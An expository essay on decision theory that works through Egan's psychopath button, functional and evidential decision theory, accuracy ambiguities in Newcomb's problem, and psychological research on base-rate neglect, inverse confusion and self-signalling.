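The share of pressers who are psychopaths now depends on whether the argument favours pressing or refraining. If it favours refraining, all the pressers are automatic, and 45 of the 540 are psychopaths, or 8.3%. If it favours pressing, the 5,000 people who follow the argument press too, and 95 of the 5,540 pressers are psychopaths, or 1.7%. Under EDT, with the usual payoffs, pressing has an expected value of −3.3 on the first figure and +3.3 on the second. An evidential decision theorist who looked up the figures could therefore find a reason to continue with whichever policy had produced them.

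In both cases, 1% of the people who follow the argument are psychopaths. Soares and Levinstein hold that FDT should use this kind of figure, because its advice makes no difference to people who act automatically. They conclude that FDT recommends shooting in Mary's case. By the same reasoning, it would recommend that Paul press, since pressing is worth +4 to the half of the population who listen. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attribute this to factors that no decision theory controls.

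Paul can use the 1% figure only if he knows that he is following the argument. A man whose disposition makes him press may also feel that he has thought it through. If Paul can't tell whether the argument or his disposition is driving his choice, he has to go back to 8.3% or 1.7%, depending on what he thinks the argument recommends.

### If pressing is part of being a psychopath

Soares and Levinstein prefer a different model of the button, in which, according to FDT, Paul should refrain from pressing it. An FDT agent asks what else would be different if her decision procedure had a different output. A causal decision theorist's diagram of Paul's case has an arrow from psychopathy to the act, whereas Soares and Levinstein's diagram for FDT has arrows from the decision procedure to both.

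They justify the second arrow by their view of what psychopathy is. They write that psychopaths "just are people who tend to act (or would act)" in certain ways in certain circumstances. An agent whose procedure would press the button is therefore a psychopath, while one whose procedure would refrain may not be. The agent refrains because "if I pressed it, I'd be a psychopath". They grant that CDT, as Joyce develops it, comes close to the same result, though a causal decision theorist might still toss a heavily biased coin and occasionally press.

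If pressing is enough to make someone a psychopath, then b is 0 and q is 1 by definition, and the base-rate objection no longer applies. But the definition also turns the 495 ordinary people who press in the original population into psychopaths, which raises the number of psychopaths from 100 to 595 and the base rate from 1% to about 6%. The 1% base rate, the 5% pressing rate among ordinary people, and this definition therefore can't all hold at once.

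Paul's survival depends on which people the button would kill. If it detects the trait that clinicians diagnose, the 495 survive, whatever we decide to call them. If it kills anyone who would press it, q is 1 as far as survival is concerned, but the button is no longer a way to get rid of psychopaths in the ordinary sense. The LessWrong participant who asked about mechanisms makes an exception for this second kind of button, and warns that it has the same difficulties as any procedure that must predict its own output.

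Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from a lasting pattern of personality and conduct, so a single act rarely settles the diagnosis. If the diagnosis required at least 15 of 20 dispositions, and willingness to press the button was one of them, a person with 5 of the other 19 would have only 6 if he pressed. The choice would determine the diagnosis only for someone with exactly 14 of the others.

Soares and Levinstein can reply that they have more than one act in mind. A decision procedure that would press this button would presumably also recommend killing in many similar situations, so a different output here would go with different outputs elsewhere. This makes the dependence more plausible for traits that consist of choices. The reply works less well for a lack of remorse or fear, which a person doesn't choose. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, the later journal version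 of the paper) describes FDT agents as considering which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome, and a person's capacity for remorse isn't such an output. A man could also press because he had accepted a bad argument about the greater good, and feel terrible afterwards.

The LessWrong questioner quotes a more guarded version of the passage, which ties the trait to the agent's decisions *if* the condition "consists in dispositions to behave in certain ways". On that wording, FDT's verdict on Egan's case depends on what psychopathy is. Under FDT, Paul should refrain if psychopathy is a set of dispositions to choose, and press if it is a condition that sometimes overrides his choices.

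### Which pressers to compare Paul with

The 15% figure would apply to Paul if he were a random member of the group of people who press. According to a post on LessWrong, EDT usually goes wrong by treating the person deciding as a random member of such a group, which is selection bias. For example, people who throw away expensive things are richer than average, but you would learn nothing about your bank balance by throwing away your watch to get evidence that you're rich, because most people who throw away watches don't do it for that reason.

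The post also describes a world in which everyone follows EDT and nobody knows whether they have Susan's condition. If they all abstain because smoking is correlated with the condition, no smokers remain to produce the correlation. Any data showing a correlation must have come from people who chose in some other way, so Susan shouldn't be compared with them. On this view EDT is sound, but its followers need to judge their own case by the frequencies in a narrower group, or reference class. The post suggests using people who are sufficiently similar and act in sufficiently similar circumstances, but says it's unclear exactly what that means.

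A commenter objects with a medical example. HIV patients who receive a certain drug treatment die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. A doctor who applied EDT to that comparison would withhold a treatment that saves lives. A defender of EDT answers that the doctor should ask how often patients die when someone who reasons as she does prescribes the drug. The commenter argues that statisticians rarely have such data and have developed methods for estimating a treatment's effect without them. The defender expects EDT to give the same answer as those methods, but invites someone else to derive this.

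The philosopher Huw Price had already defended EDT in a similar way. *Egan and Agents*, a paper on Egan's dilemma, discusses Price's example of Coco, who loves chocolate. A bodily state that leads to migraine also makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate doesn't cause the migraine. Under naive EDT, Coco should decline chocolate, since people who decline it rarely have the state. Price replies that most of those people didn't want any, whereas Coco would be declining to avoid bad news about his health. By a principle of total evidence, he must take this motive into account. He doesn't know how common the state is among people who decline for that reason, so he should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

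*Egan and Agents* points out that this defence threatens to make Paul press. He doesn't know how many of the people who refrain to avoid learning that they are psychopaths are in fact psychopaths. If he too ignores the correlation, he has no reason not to press. The paper answers that Paul doesn't need that figure, because the button won't kill him if he leaves it alone, whatever his type or motive.

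Price's argument could still help Paul if it applied to the people who press. The right figure would then be the share of psychopaths among those who press because they have concluded that they should. *Egan and Agents* argues against this extension. It treats psychopathy as an explanation of the values Paul reasons from, so a perfectly reasoned decision to press would still be a sign of psychopathy.

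The paper also suggests what an agent should do when the narrower figures are missing. If an option is evidence about something it can't affect, the agent should use the same probability for every option, by default the average of q and r. In the paper's example, Paul values being a psychopath at −10, being killed at −100 and surviving in a world without psychopaths at +20. With q at 90% and r at 20%, the average is 55%, so pressing is worth −51.5 and refraining −5.5. Under the same rule, Coco should eat his chocolate, since eating is worth −54 and abstaining −55. The paper therefore gets the intuitive answer in both cases.

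The example doesn't really test the rule against CDT, though, because its prior is 25%, and with these payoffs a causal decision theorist refrains at any probability above 17%. A plain average is also hard to justify. Since π = pq + (1 − p)r, averaging q and r with equal weights gives the prior of someone who thinks he is 50% likely to press, and a man who expects to refrain has no reason to use that prior. If q were 9% and r near 0, the average would be about 4.5%, and Paul, following the rule, would press a button that is too dangerous by EDT's standard.

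Paul might do better to estimate the figures for people like himself. The prior he needs is the share of psychopaths among people who are offered the button and take the question seriously, and the press rates he needs are those of people in that group who choose by argument. The LessWrong participant who started from a prior of about 0.2% thinks that a man who worries about decision theory is less likely than average to be a psychopath, because psychopaths tend to be impulsive and unreflective. Keep that prior, and suppose that argument affects both types in much the same way, so that a is 30% and b is 25%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. In a group of a million such people, 600 of the 2,000 psychopaths press and so do 249,500 of the other 998,000, which gives

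q = 600/250,100 = 0.24%.

Pressing hardly changes Paul's opinion of himself. It is worth about +4.8 under both theories, and the conflict that Egan describes disappears.

These figures are compatible with a q of 15% for the whole population only on the strong assumption that nearly all the psychopaths who press do so without thinking, while no ordinary person does. Suppose that 4 psychopaths and 1,980 others among the 10,000 take the question seriously, and that about 1 of the psychopaths and 495 of the others then press. Another 89 psychopaths must press without thinking to bring the psychopathic pressers up to 90. If instead everyone who presses has thought about it first, q stays at 15% among thoughtful pressers, however much lower the prior is in the narrower group. To show that the statistic doesn't apply to him, Paul therefore needs evidence that most psychopaths who press do so without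 thinking, in addition to being thoughtful himself.

Selection can also raise the chance that Paul is a psychopath. Most ordinary people might immediately dismiss the idea of killing millions of strangers, while most psychopaths give it serious thought. If 80 of the 100 psychopaths and 396 of the 9,900 others take the question seriously, 17% of the people in Paul's position are psychopaths before any of them has chosen. CDT then advises him not to press, and so does EDT unless the others in the group are nearly four times as likely as the psychopaths to press.

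## The same ambiguity in Newcomb's problem

Like Paul's choice, the player's choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about something that was settled before she made it. The dispute between EDT and CDT grew out of this problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) brought it to philosophers' attention. A being that predicts people's choices has prepared two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She knows these rules but not the prediction, and the money is already in place when she chooses.

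| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT normally advises taking one box, because people who do so have usually won the million. CDT advises taking both, because whatever is in the opaque box, taking the other one adds $1,000. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) say that Newcomb, a colleague of Benford's, would have taken one box himself.

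### What "99% accurate" can mean

Nozick gives no figure for the being's accuracy. The player knows that it has often predicted choices correctly, hers included, and has never been wrong about her as far as she knows. She therefore believes that it will almost certainly be right this time. Later versions tend to supply a number. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, a set of lecture notes, the predictor is "known to be 99% accurate". That could mean any of these:

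- Whichever choice a player makes, there is a 99% chance that the being predicted it. This is P(prediction | choice).
- Whichever prediction the being makes, there is a 99% chance that the player does as predicted. This is P(choice | prediction).
- Of all the being's predictions, 99% are correct.

EDT values an act by how likely the million is given that act, so it needs P(prediction | choice). *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) takes accuracy to be this kind of probability, the chance that the being predicted one box given that the player took one. P(choice | prediction) corresponds to Paul's press rate a, the chance that a psychopath presses. Using it in place of P(prediction | choice) is inverse confusion.

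Suppose that 1,000 people play and only 10 of them take one box. The being doesn't study anybody. It predicts "two boxes" every time.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Took both boxes | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Total | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The being correctly predicts the choices of 990 players in 1,000, or 99%. Of the players it expected to take both boxes, 99% did. But the opaque box is empty whatever a player does, so her choice is no evidence about what is in it. Under both EDT and CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking only the opaque box is worth nothing.

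A predictor could achieve such a record without special insight if the stakes led nearly everyone to make the same choice. The forum post *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* includes this among the possible explanations of the being's success. The being might simulate brains, or be a very good psychologist "exploiting a lopsided payoff structure".

The ambiguity matters much less when players are evenly divided. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) cites a *Guardian* poll in which 53.5% of 31,854 voters chose one box and 46.5% chose both. If a predictor were right about 99% of those voters, it would still be right about 98.1% of the one-boxers even if all its mistakes were about them, and about 97.8% of the two-boxers if all its mistakes were about them instead. EDT needs the predictor's accuracy among players who make each choice, and a high overall score ensures that this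 is high for both choices only if the error rate is small compared with the share of players who make the rarer choice. In the group of 1,000, the error rate and the share of one-boxers were both 1%. If the being had made 5 mistakes instead of 10, it would have predicted at least 5 of the 10 one-boxers correctly.

### How much the choice has to reveal

Write x for the probability that the opaque box holds the million given that the player takes one box, and y for the same probability given that she takes both. The EDT values, in dollars, are

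- one box: 1,000,000x
- both boxes: 1,000,000y + 1,000

One-boxing is better under EDT only if

x − y > 0.001.

One-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff if the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier for one-boxers than for two-boxers. This threshold is the sure gain of $1,000 divided by the $1,000,000 at stake. Both conditional probabilities matter here, whereas only q mattered in Paul's case.

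Discussions of Newcomb's problem often give a different threshold, which is that the being must be right with a probability of more than 0.5005. To get this figure, assume that it is equally accurate about both choices and call its accuracy c. Then x = c and y = 1 − c, and the condition becomes

2c − 1 > 0.001, or c > 0.5005.

Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, makes the same assumption without comment. He uses a probability of 0.9 that the prediction is accurate for both acts, which gives taking one box an expected value of $900,000 and taking both $101,000. Johnson likewise describes a predictor as "very accurate, say 99%" and enters 0.99 for each choice.

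If the two accuracies differ, their sum must be more than 1.001. The 0.5005 threshold is still correct for their simple average, but it can be badly wrong for the overall share of correct predictions, which depends on how many people make each choice.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Players taking one box | Right overall | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both |
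|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts two boxes | 0% | 100% | 1% | 99% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Equally accurate | 99% | 99% | any share | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Rarely predicts one box | 2% | 99% | 90% | 11.7% | $20,000 | $11,000 |

The being in the last row mispredicts 88% of players, but an evidential decision theorist should still take one box. A one-boxer has a 2% chance of the million and a two-boxer has a 1% chance. This difference of one percentage point is ten times the 0.1 point needed to favor one-boxing.

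Because the threshold is so low, inverse confusion rarely changes which choice a player should make under EDT in Newcomb's problem. Suppose there are 100,000 players, and 99% do as predicted whichever prediction the being makes. It predicts one box for only 100 players, of whom 99 take one. It predicts two boxes for the other 99,900, of whom 999 take one anyway. So 99 of the 1,098 one-boxers, or 9%, win the million. Someone who confused the two conditional probabilities would put the figure at 99%. But almost no two-boxers win the million, so one-boxing is worth about $90,000 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. With this kind of 99% accuracy, a player should take both boxes under EDT only if the being makes one of its two predictions for fewer than about 1 player in 99,000.

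### What Nozick's description settles

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, argued that the story covers several different problems, because a reliable predictor need not make the million likely given one choice and unlikely given the other. Nozick's opening description is open to this criticism. The player's probability that the being is right about her is an average of its accuracy about each choice, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to make that choice. If she is 99% sure that she will take both boxes, she can be 99% sure that the prediction is correct and also think that a one-boxer would find nothing. The table for 1,000 players then describes one person's beliefs. (For Levi, who denied that deliberating agents have act credences, she couldn't calculate this average at all.)

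Craig reports, however, that Nozick later asks readers to suppose that everyone who took only the opaque box won the million, and that all the "shrewdies" who took both went home with $1,000. This tells the player what happened to people who made each choice. If she is like them, x is close to 1 and y is close to 0, and she doesn't need to know how many people chose each way. Egan's remark that most shooters have the lesion supplies the same kind of information. Levi's criticism therefore applies to versions that give only an accuracy figure, but not to Nozick's full version.

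Another reply is to leave out the predictor and simply stipulate that the million is probably there if the player takes one box and probably not there if she takes both. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) object that she needs a reason to believe this while also believing that her choice has no influence on the box, and the predictor supplied that reason. They add that the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined if the probability of one-boxing is zero. A rational player would give one-boxing a probability of zero unless she accepted the stipulated probabilities, but she can accept them only if the probability of one-boxing is above zero. They conclude that these requirements generate an endless regress, and that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

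The two requirements depend on each other, but that doesn't create a regress. A player who has just heard the story can accept the figures while still undecided about what to do, and she then meets both requirements at once. She could also take the figures from the record of earlier players, whose choices had a chance of happening. Maitzen and Wilson do show that the conditional probabilities can't describe a player who is already certain of her choice.

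### Two ways of factoring one table

Wolpert and Benford think the two camps are playing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and trace the disagreement to the ways in which each breaks up the joint probability of a choice and a prediction, meaning the probability that both occur:

- Fearful: P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction | choice)
- Realist: P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction)

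In Fearful's game, the being sets P(prediction | choice), so the player can't affect its accuracy. She sets only P(choice), and she does best by taking one box with probability 1. In Realist's game, the being sets P(prediction) and the player sets P(choice | prediction). Since she can't see the prediction, she has to use the same probabilities whatever it was, and she does best by taking both boxes with probability 1.

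Wolpert and Benford then prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the being is right with probability α about both kinds of player, and a share z of players take both boxes. Among players for whom it predicted two boxes, the odds of taking both are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). Among those for whom it predicted one, they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). If players choose independently of the prediction, the two odds must be equal. As long as some players make each choice, that requires

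α² = (1 − α)²,

so α has to be one half. If the being is any better than a coin toss, Realist isn't free to choose any mixture of acts independently of the prediction. And if Realist does have that freedom, the being can't guarantee its accuracy. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed, and that it has a single correct answer once someone specifies the game.

They also call the being's accuracy a red herring. Their proof works for any α above one half, but the exact value matters to Fearful's advice. If α is 0.5003, Fearful should take both boxes. The proof also assumes accuracy in the sense of P(prediction | choice). The being that always predicted two boxes was right 99% of the time, even though its predictions were independent of the players' choices.

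The existence of two factorisations can't explain the dispute, because every joint distribution has both, as in Paul's case, provided that each choice and each prediction has some chance of occurring. In an example with 1,000 players, 200 take one box, 800 take both, and a being correctly predicts the choices of 99% of each group.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
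| Took one box | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Took both boxes | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both accept every number in this table. The contradiction that Wolpert and Benford prove arises only if the two-boxer also believes that choices are statistically independent of predictions, which a causal decision theorist doesn't have to believe. She believes that her choice doesn't *cause* the prediction. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as fever and Koplik's spots are in measles. She can agree that 99% of one-boxers win the million and only 1% of two-boxers do, and still take both boxes.

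### What stays fixed when the player chooses

The two camps use different numbers from the table to compare the acts. The evidential decision theorist uses the figures for each row, so x is 99% and y is 1%, and she values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000. The causal decision theorist uses the figure for the column. If she regards herself as a random member of the group, the probability that the million is there is 20.6% whatever she does, so she values one box at $206,000 and both at $207,000. Her 20.6% corresponds to Paul's prior π, and the evidential theorist's 99% corresponds to his posterior q.

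Wolpert and Benford's account is more accurate when read this way, since Fearful holds P(prediction | choice) fixed and Realist holds P(prediction) fixed. But asking players to specify which game they are in only restates the dispute. Nozick already specifies that the being made its prediction earlier and that the player can't affect it. Evidential decision theorists accept these causal facts but deny that they should determine the probabilities used to value an act.

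Wolpert and Benford also say that the resolution needs no account of causation, only probability theory and the usual axioms of utility. The "pseudo Newcomb problem" in Levi's *A Note on Newcombmania* (1982), which Johnson quotes, makes this hard to accept. Well before the player chooses, a demon draws one opaque box from each of two urns. In urn 1, 10 boxes hold a million dollars and 90 are empty. In urn 2, 90 hold a million and 10 are empty. The player can take the box from urn 1 together with a transparent box containing $1,000, or just the box from urn 2.

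The probability of a million is 90% if she takes one box and 10% if she takes two, as with Craig's predictor, and the expected values are again $900,000 and $101,000. This time CDT also recommends taking one box, because the player's choice determines which opaque box she gets, although the demon has already filled and drawn both. In 81% of cases, the box from urn 2 holds a million and the box from urn 1 is empty. CDT gives opposite advice in the two problems even though the payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same, so those numbers alone don't determine which act it favours.

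The order of events raises a similar difficulty. Wolpert and Benford point out that their equations contain no time variable, so they apply equally well if the being "predicts" by looking at the choice after the player has made it. They find the contrast between the two sides starker in this version, because Realist would have to believe that she could hide her choice from an observer, but they don't use it to argue for either side. A causal decision theorist would not assume that she could hide her choice. If the being fills the box after watching her, her choice causes the contents, so she takes one box. Craig reports that Nozick likewise saw no problem when the predictor literally sees the future, and would then take only the opaque box. Nozick also considered a version in which the being predicts first, the player chooses, and the being then places the money according to its prediction.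 He concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state, regardless of when the state is fixed.

Nozick supported this with a case that has no predictor. A man knows that his father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. The disease also makes people intellectually inclined. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball, valuing them at −20 and −25 if he has the disease and at 100 and 95 if he doesn't. EDT advises baseball if his probability of having the disease is more than 5/120, or about 4.2 percentage points, higher given graduate school than given baseball. Nozick called that advice "perfectly wild", because the man's career can't change who his father was.

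Philosophers have also disagreed about what to hold fixed when asking what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Craig contrasts David Lewis's view with Terence Horgan's. Lewis holds the past fixed, so if a two-boxer had taken only the opaque box, its contents would have been the same and she would have been $1,000 poorer. Horgan instead holds the being's accuracy fixed, so the being would have foreseen her different choice and she would have won the million.

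Horgan defends his choice on practical grounds, arguing that the player is virtually certain the being has predicted correctly and so should disregard possibilities in which it is wrong. This argument contains the original ambiguity. A player who expects to take both boxes can be virtually certain that the being is right about her, even if she faces the being that always predicts two boxes. It doesn't follow that the being would have been right if she had taken one. Horgan needs her to be confident that the being is accurate given each choice, and Nozick's record of earlier players would give her that confidence. With that record, EDT clearly favours one box, but Lewis can accept the whole record and still hold the contents of the box fixed.

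## How people reverse conditional probabilities about others and themselves

The objection to Egan's puzzle assumes that people easily mistake P(A | B) for P(B | A). In 1982 David Eddy reported that physicians seemed to make this mistake with a problem about mammograms. In the problem, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but 10% of women without cancer also test positive. About 95% of the physicians in Eddy's informal sample estimated that a woman who tests positive has around a 75% chance of having cancer.

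Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. So do 990 of the 9,900 women without cancer. Of the 1,070 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or 7.5%, so the physicians' answer was ten times too high. The problem has the same structure as Paul's, with cancer as the type and a positive test in place of pressing the button.

### Ignoring the base rate or reversing the probability

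Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, compares two explanations of the physicians' answer. Someone who ignored the base rate but used both test rates would calculate

a/(a + b) = 80/(80 + 10) = 89%.

Someone who committed inverse confusion would repeat the detection rate, 80%. Mandel reports that most of Eddy's physicians answered between 70% and 80%, which is closer to that figure than to 89%. But a single problem can't show that they committed inverse confusion, because a physician might also have started from 89% and lowered the estimate out of caution.

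The two mistakes are easier to tell apart when b varies. The next table applies them to Paul's case, assuming that the prior is 1% and that 90% of psychopaths press the button.

| Press rate among others (b) | Correct posterior (q) | Ignoring the base rate | Inverse confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 5% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 90% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 69.2% | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 50% | 90% |

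In the last row, everyone is equally likely to press, so pressing is no evidence of whether someone is a psychopath. A person who ignores the base rate still lowers his estimate as ordinary people become more likely to press, whereas under inverse confusion the estimate stays at 90%.

Mandel and Gaëlle Villejoubert had separated the mistakes in an earlier experiment. In a series of problems, they asked 45 people for the probability that a hypothesis was true given some evidence, and the probability that it was false given the same evidence. Mandel notes that inverse confusion could explain how the answers departed from Bayes' rule even though the base rates of the competing hypotheses were constant.

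This is a good test because it can distinguish inverse confusion from simple neglect of base rates. Suppose two types are equally common, and 90% of one and 60% of the other press. Someone who ignores the base rates still gets the correct probability that a presser is of the first type, 90/(90 + 60) = 60%. Someone who reverses the conditional probabilities answers 90% for the first type and 60% for the second, which add up to 150%. If the press rates were 30% and 20%, the answers would add up to only 50%. Villejoubert and Mandel found that the reversed probabilities predicted both how far people's estimates were from the correct ones and how far the sums of their paired answers were from 100%. The sample was small, but simple neglect of base rates would not produce the second pattern, because a/(a + b) and b/(a + b) always add up to 100%.

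These results make the LessWrong respondent's diagnosis psychologically plausible. They don't show that Egan's readers made the mistake, because a reader who takes Paul's belief as a statement of q doesn't need to reverse a conditional probability.

### Counts instead of percentages

People reason about conditional probabilities much better with counts than with percentages. According to Mandel, the share of correct answers to the mammogram problem more than doubled when researchers described it with counts of women. In a later comparison, 6% of medical students solved such a problem when it used percentages, and 42% solved it when it used counts. Diagrams that show one group inside another also help.

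Researchers disagree about why counts help, but counts do shorten the calculation. A reader told that "80 women with cancer test positive and 990 without cancer test positive" needs only those two numbers, which already reflect the 1% base rate. With percentages, the reader must first multiply each test rate by the size of the group it applies to.

Even with counts, more than half of the medical students got the answer wrong. Nobody can supply such counts for Paul's button without making up a value for b.

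Mandel and J. J. Williams tried a procedure closer to everyday experience. In each of 28 problems, participants saw 20 patients one at a time and learned whether each carried a virus and whether each had an illness. They then estimated a conditional probability, whose true value ranged from 0 to 1 across the problems. They overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. When asked which patients mattered, they also gave weight to irrelevant ones, such as patients without the virus when the question was about patients who had it. Paul would make the same mistake if he let people who refrained affect his estimate of what proportion of pressers are psychopaths.

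### Judging character from behaviour

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen observed that their colleagues tended to assume that people who show a sign have a diagnosis as often as people with the diagnosis show the sign. Robyn Dawes and three colleagues tested whether people make this error when judging personality in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993). Earlier experiments had mostly used hypothetical problems with base rates supplied by the experimenter, which participants might have ignored because they didn't believe them. Dawes and his colleagues had participants estimate the base rates themselves.

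The test relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule. Dividing q by a gives

q/a = π/p,

where p is the share of people who press. So q equals a only if there are exactly as many pressers as psychopaths. In the population of 10,000 there are 585 pressers and 100 psychopaths, and q is smaller than a by the same factor of 5.85. Anyone who equates the two conditional probabilities while giving different figures for the two base rates is contradicting himself.

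Comparisons within each person's answers showed that Dawes's participants equated the inverse probabilities without equating the base rates. The participants supplied the numbers themselves, so their answers can't be explained by their rejecting the experimenter's figures. Of all the experiments on judging others, this one is the closest to Paul's situation, because he too has to estimate how common psychopaths are and how many people would press the button.

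Dawes (1999) later criticised therapists who made the same inference by taking common complaints, such as an eating disorder or a poor body image, as signs that a patient had repressed memories of abuse in a satanic cult. Dawes thought the base rate of a cult upbringing might be zero and called the inference "just flat out irrational". Even if one person in 100,000 grew up in such a cult, all of them developed the complaint, and 5% of other people had it, about 5,000 others would have the complaint for every cult survivor. A patient with the complaint would then have about a 0.02% chance of being a survivor. A therapist who knew only that cult survivors always have the complaint could easily overestimate that chance.

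### Changing the evidence about oneself

A patient interpreting her own test result has more information than the mammogram problem provides. Mandel points out that a woman who knows she has several risk factors should start from a prior above the base rate for her age. He adds that, if people are too optimistic, they may give too little weight to factors that increase their risk and too much to those that reduce it. This suggests that people might judge themselves by different rules than they apply to strangers.

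Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people would go further and change the evidence. They told 38 undergraduates that the study was about medical aspects of athletics. The students each held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told them that an inborn heart condition shortens life, and that a person's tolerance for cold after exercise reveals it. Some students heard that a bad heart raises this tolerance, and others heard that it lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

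Most students' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes them as "cheating on their own diagnosis". Keeping an arm in cold water can't repair a heart, so the students behaved as Susan would if she gave up smoking because smokers tend to have the hidden condition.

The change also made the evidence uninformative. Suppose half of people have healthy hearts, and tolerance rises naturally in 80% of those people and 20% of everyone else. A person whose tolerance rises then has an 80% chance of having a healthy heart. But if everyone who knows about the test deliberately holds on longer, tolerance rises in all of them, and the chance is 50% again. A student who used the 80% figure would be using the wrong reference class, people who weren't trying to hold on longer.

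This mistake is different from inverse confusion, and the experiment can't show whether the students made both. They learned how a bad heart affects tolerance, which is information about a and b. To conclude that they had healthy hearts, they also needed a prior. Quattrone and Tversky measured how long students kept their arms in the water, and that time could shift in the same direction whether a student estimated q correctly or reversed a.

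In their other experiment, they gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student who voted could expect like-minded people to vote too. Under the other, the student's vote was no sign of the result. A single vote had the same causal effect under both, but more students said they would vote when the theory made their vote a sign of a good result. These students only had to state an intention, which takes no effort, whereas those in the first experiment had to put up with cold water.

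Neither experiment shows how people would decide in Paul's position. Students who sought good news were acting against CDT. But if Paul refrains, his choice alone would not show whether he was seeking good news or had raised his prior while deliberating and then followed CDT.

In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) found a similar result with a different trait. Women changed how long they tolerated pain when told that tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in later life, but the effort they reported changed in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, where people searched for hidden pictures after hearing that performance was linked to self-control.

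Fernbach and colleagues explain the denial by proposing that people see two possible causes of their actions, free choice and something outside conscious control. A woman who holds on longer and attributes it to her body can take it as evidence about her skin, but not if she admits that she was trying. Because people are unsure how much each cause contributed, they can credit whichever one has the better implications for them.

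### When people treat a choice as evidence

Other experiments found people reasoning more like causal decision theorists. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people think of a choice as an intervention, an act that sets something from outside. An event that someone brings about by intervening is no evidence of its normal causes. For example, if you push a barometer's needle down by hand, its position is no longer evidence about the weather.

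Hagmayer and Sloman supported this with four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a story instead of the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants drew similar conclusions from choices and from interventions.

If people always reasoned this way, Paul's pressing would not change his opinion of himself, and he would evaluate pressing using his prior probability of being a psychopath. He would still need the right prior. Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, asked participants to estimate probabilities in a story where one hidden cause had several effects. Participants considered a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. Their estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as Hagmayer and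 Sloman's theory predicts, but didn't reflect how common the hidden cause was.

Ignoring the base rate is a mistake under CDT as well, because CDT weighs outcomes by the prior. For Paul, raising the prior that he is a psychopath from 1% to 20% changes the value of pressing from +4 to −15. A person who treats pressing as an intervention and ignores the base rate cannot tell these cases apart. So people can neglect base rates without reversing a conditional probability or treating their own choices as evidence.

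The cold-water students seem to have done the opposite of Hagmayer and Sloman's participants. To reconcile the findings, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) suggested in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people who intervene can still choose to see their act as an observation, but only if the situation is imprecise enough to allow it. In four experiments, participants tracked dots and were told to go as fast as they could. They were also told that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave exact figures. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, a 2026 study of deception, offers a similar but speculative explanation for its own results with uncertain feedback.

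Pressing a button is a very precise act. A person can be unsure whether her heart or her willpower kept her in cold water for ten more seconds, but Paul could hardly doubt that he pressed the button deliberately. The vagueness account therefore suggests that ordinary people in Paul's place would see pressing as their own free choice and so as no sign of psychopathy, which would also be the more flattering conclusion. However, the researchers studied small changes in performance, and someone who decided to kill millions of people might find it hard not to draw conclusions about himself.

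### Self-signalling and the prior

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a model in which people choose partly for the sake of what their choices reveal to them. They call this self-signalling. It applies to a trait that matters to a person, that introspection can't reach, and that behaviour might reveal. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec write the value of an act as

total utility = outcome utility + w × diagnostic utility.

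Outcome utility, such as the pain of the water, is what the act is worth apart from anything the person learns from it. Diagnostic utility is how much better or worse the person's self-image becomes, and w is the weight the person puts on it. In the model, a person's self-image before acting is a prior probability distribution over the possible types. With only two types, it is π before the act and q or r afterward.

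If someone assigns a utility of −20 to having the type and 0 to not having it, the diagnostic utility of pressing is −20(q − π). In the population of 10,000, q − π is about 14 percentage points, so the loss is about 2.9. Someone who is already certain of his type loses nothing, because no act could change his opinion.

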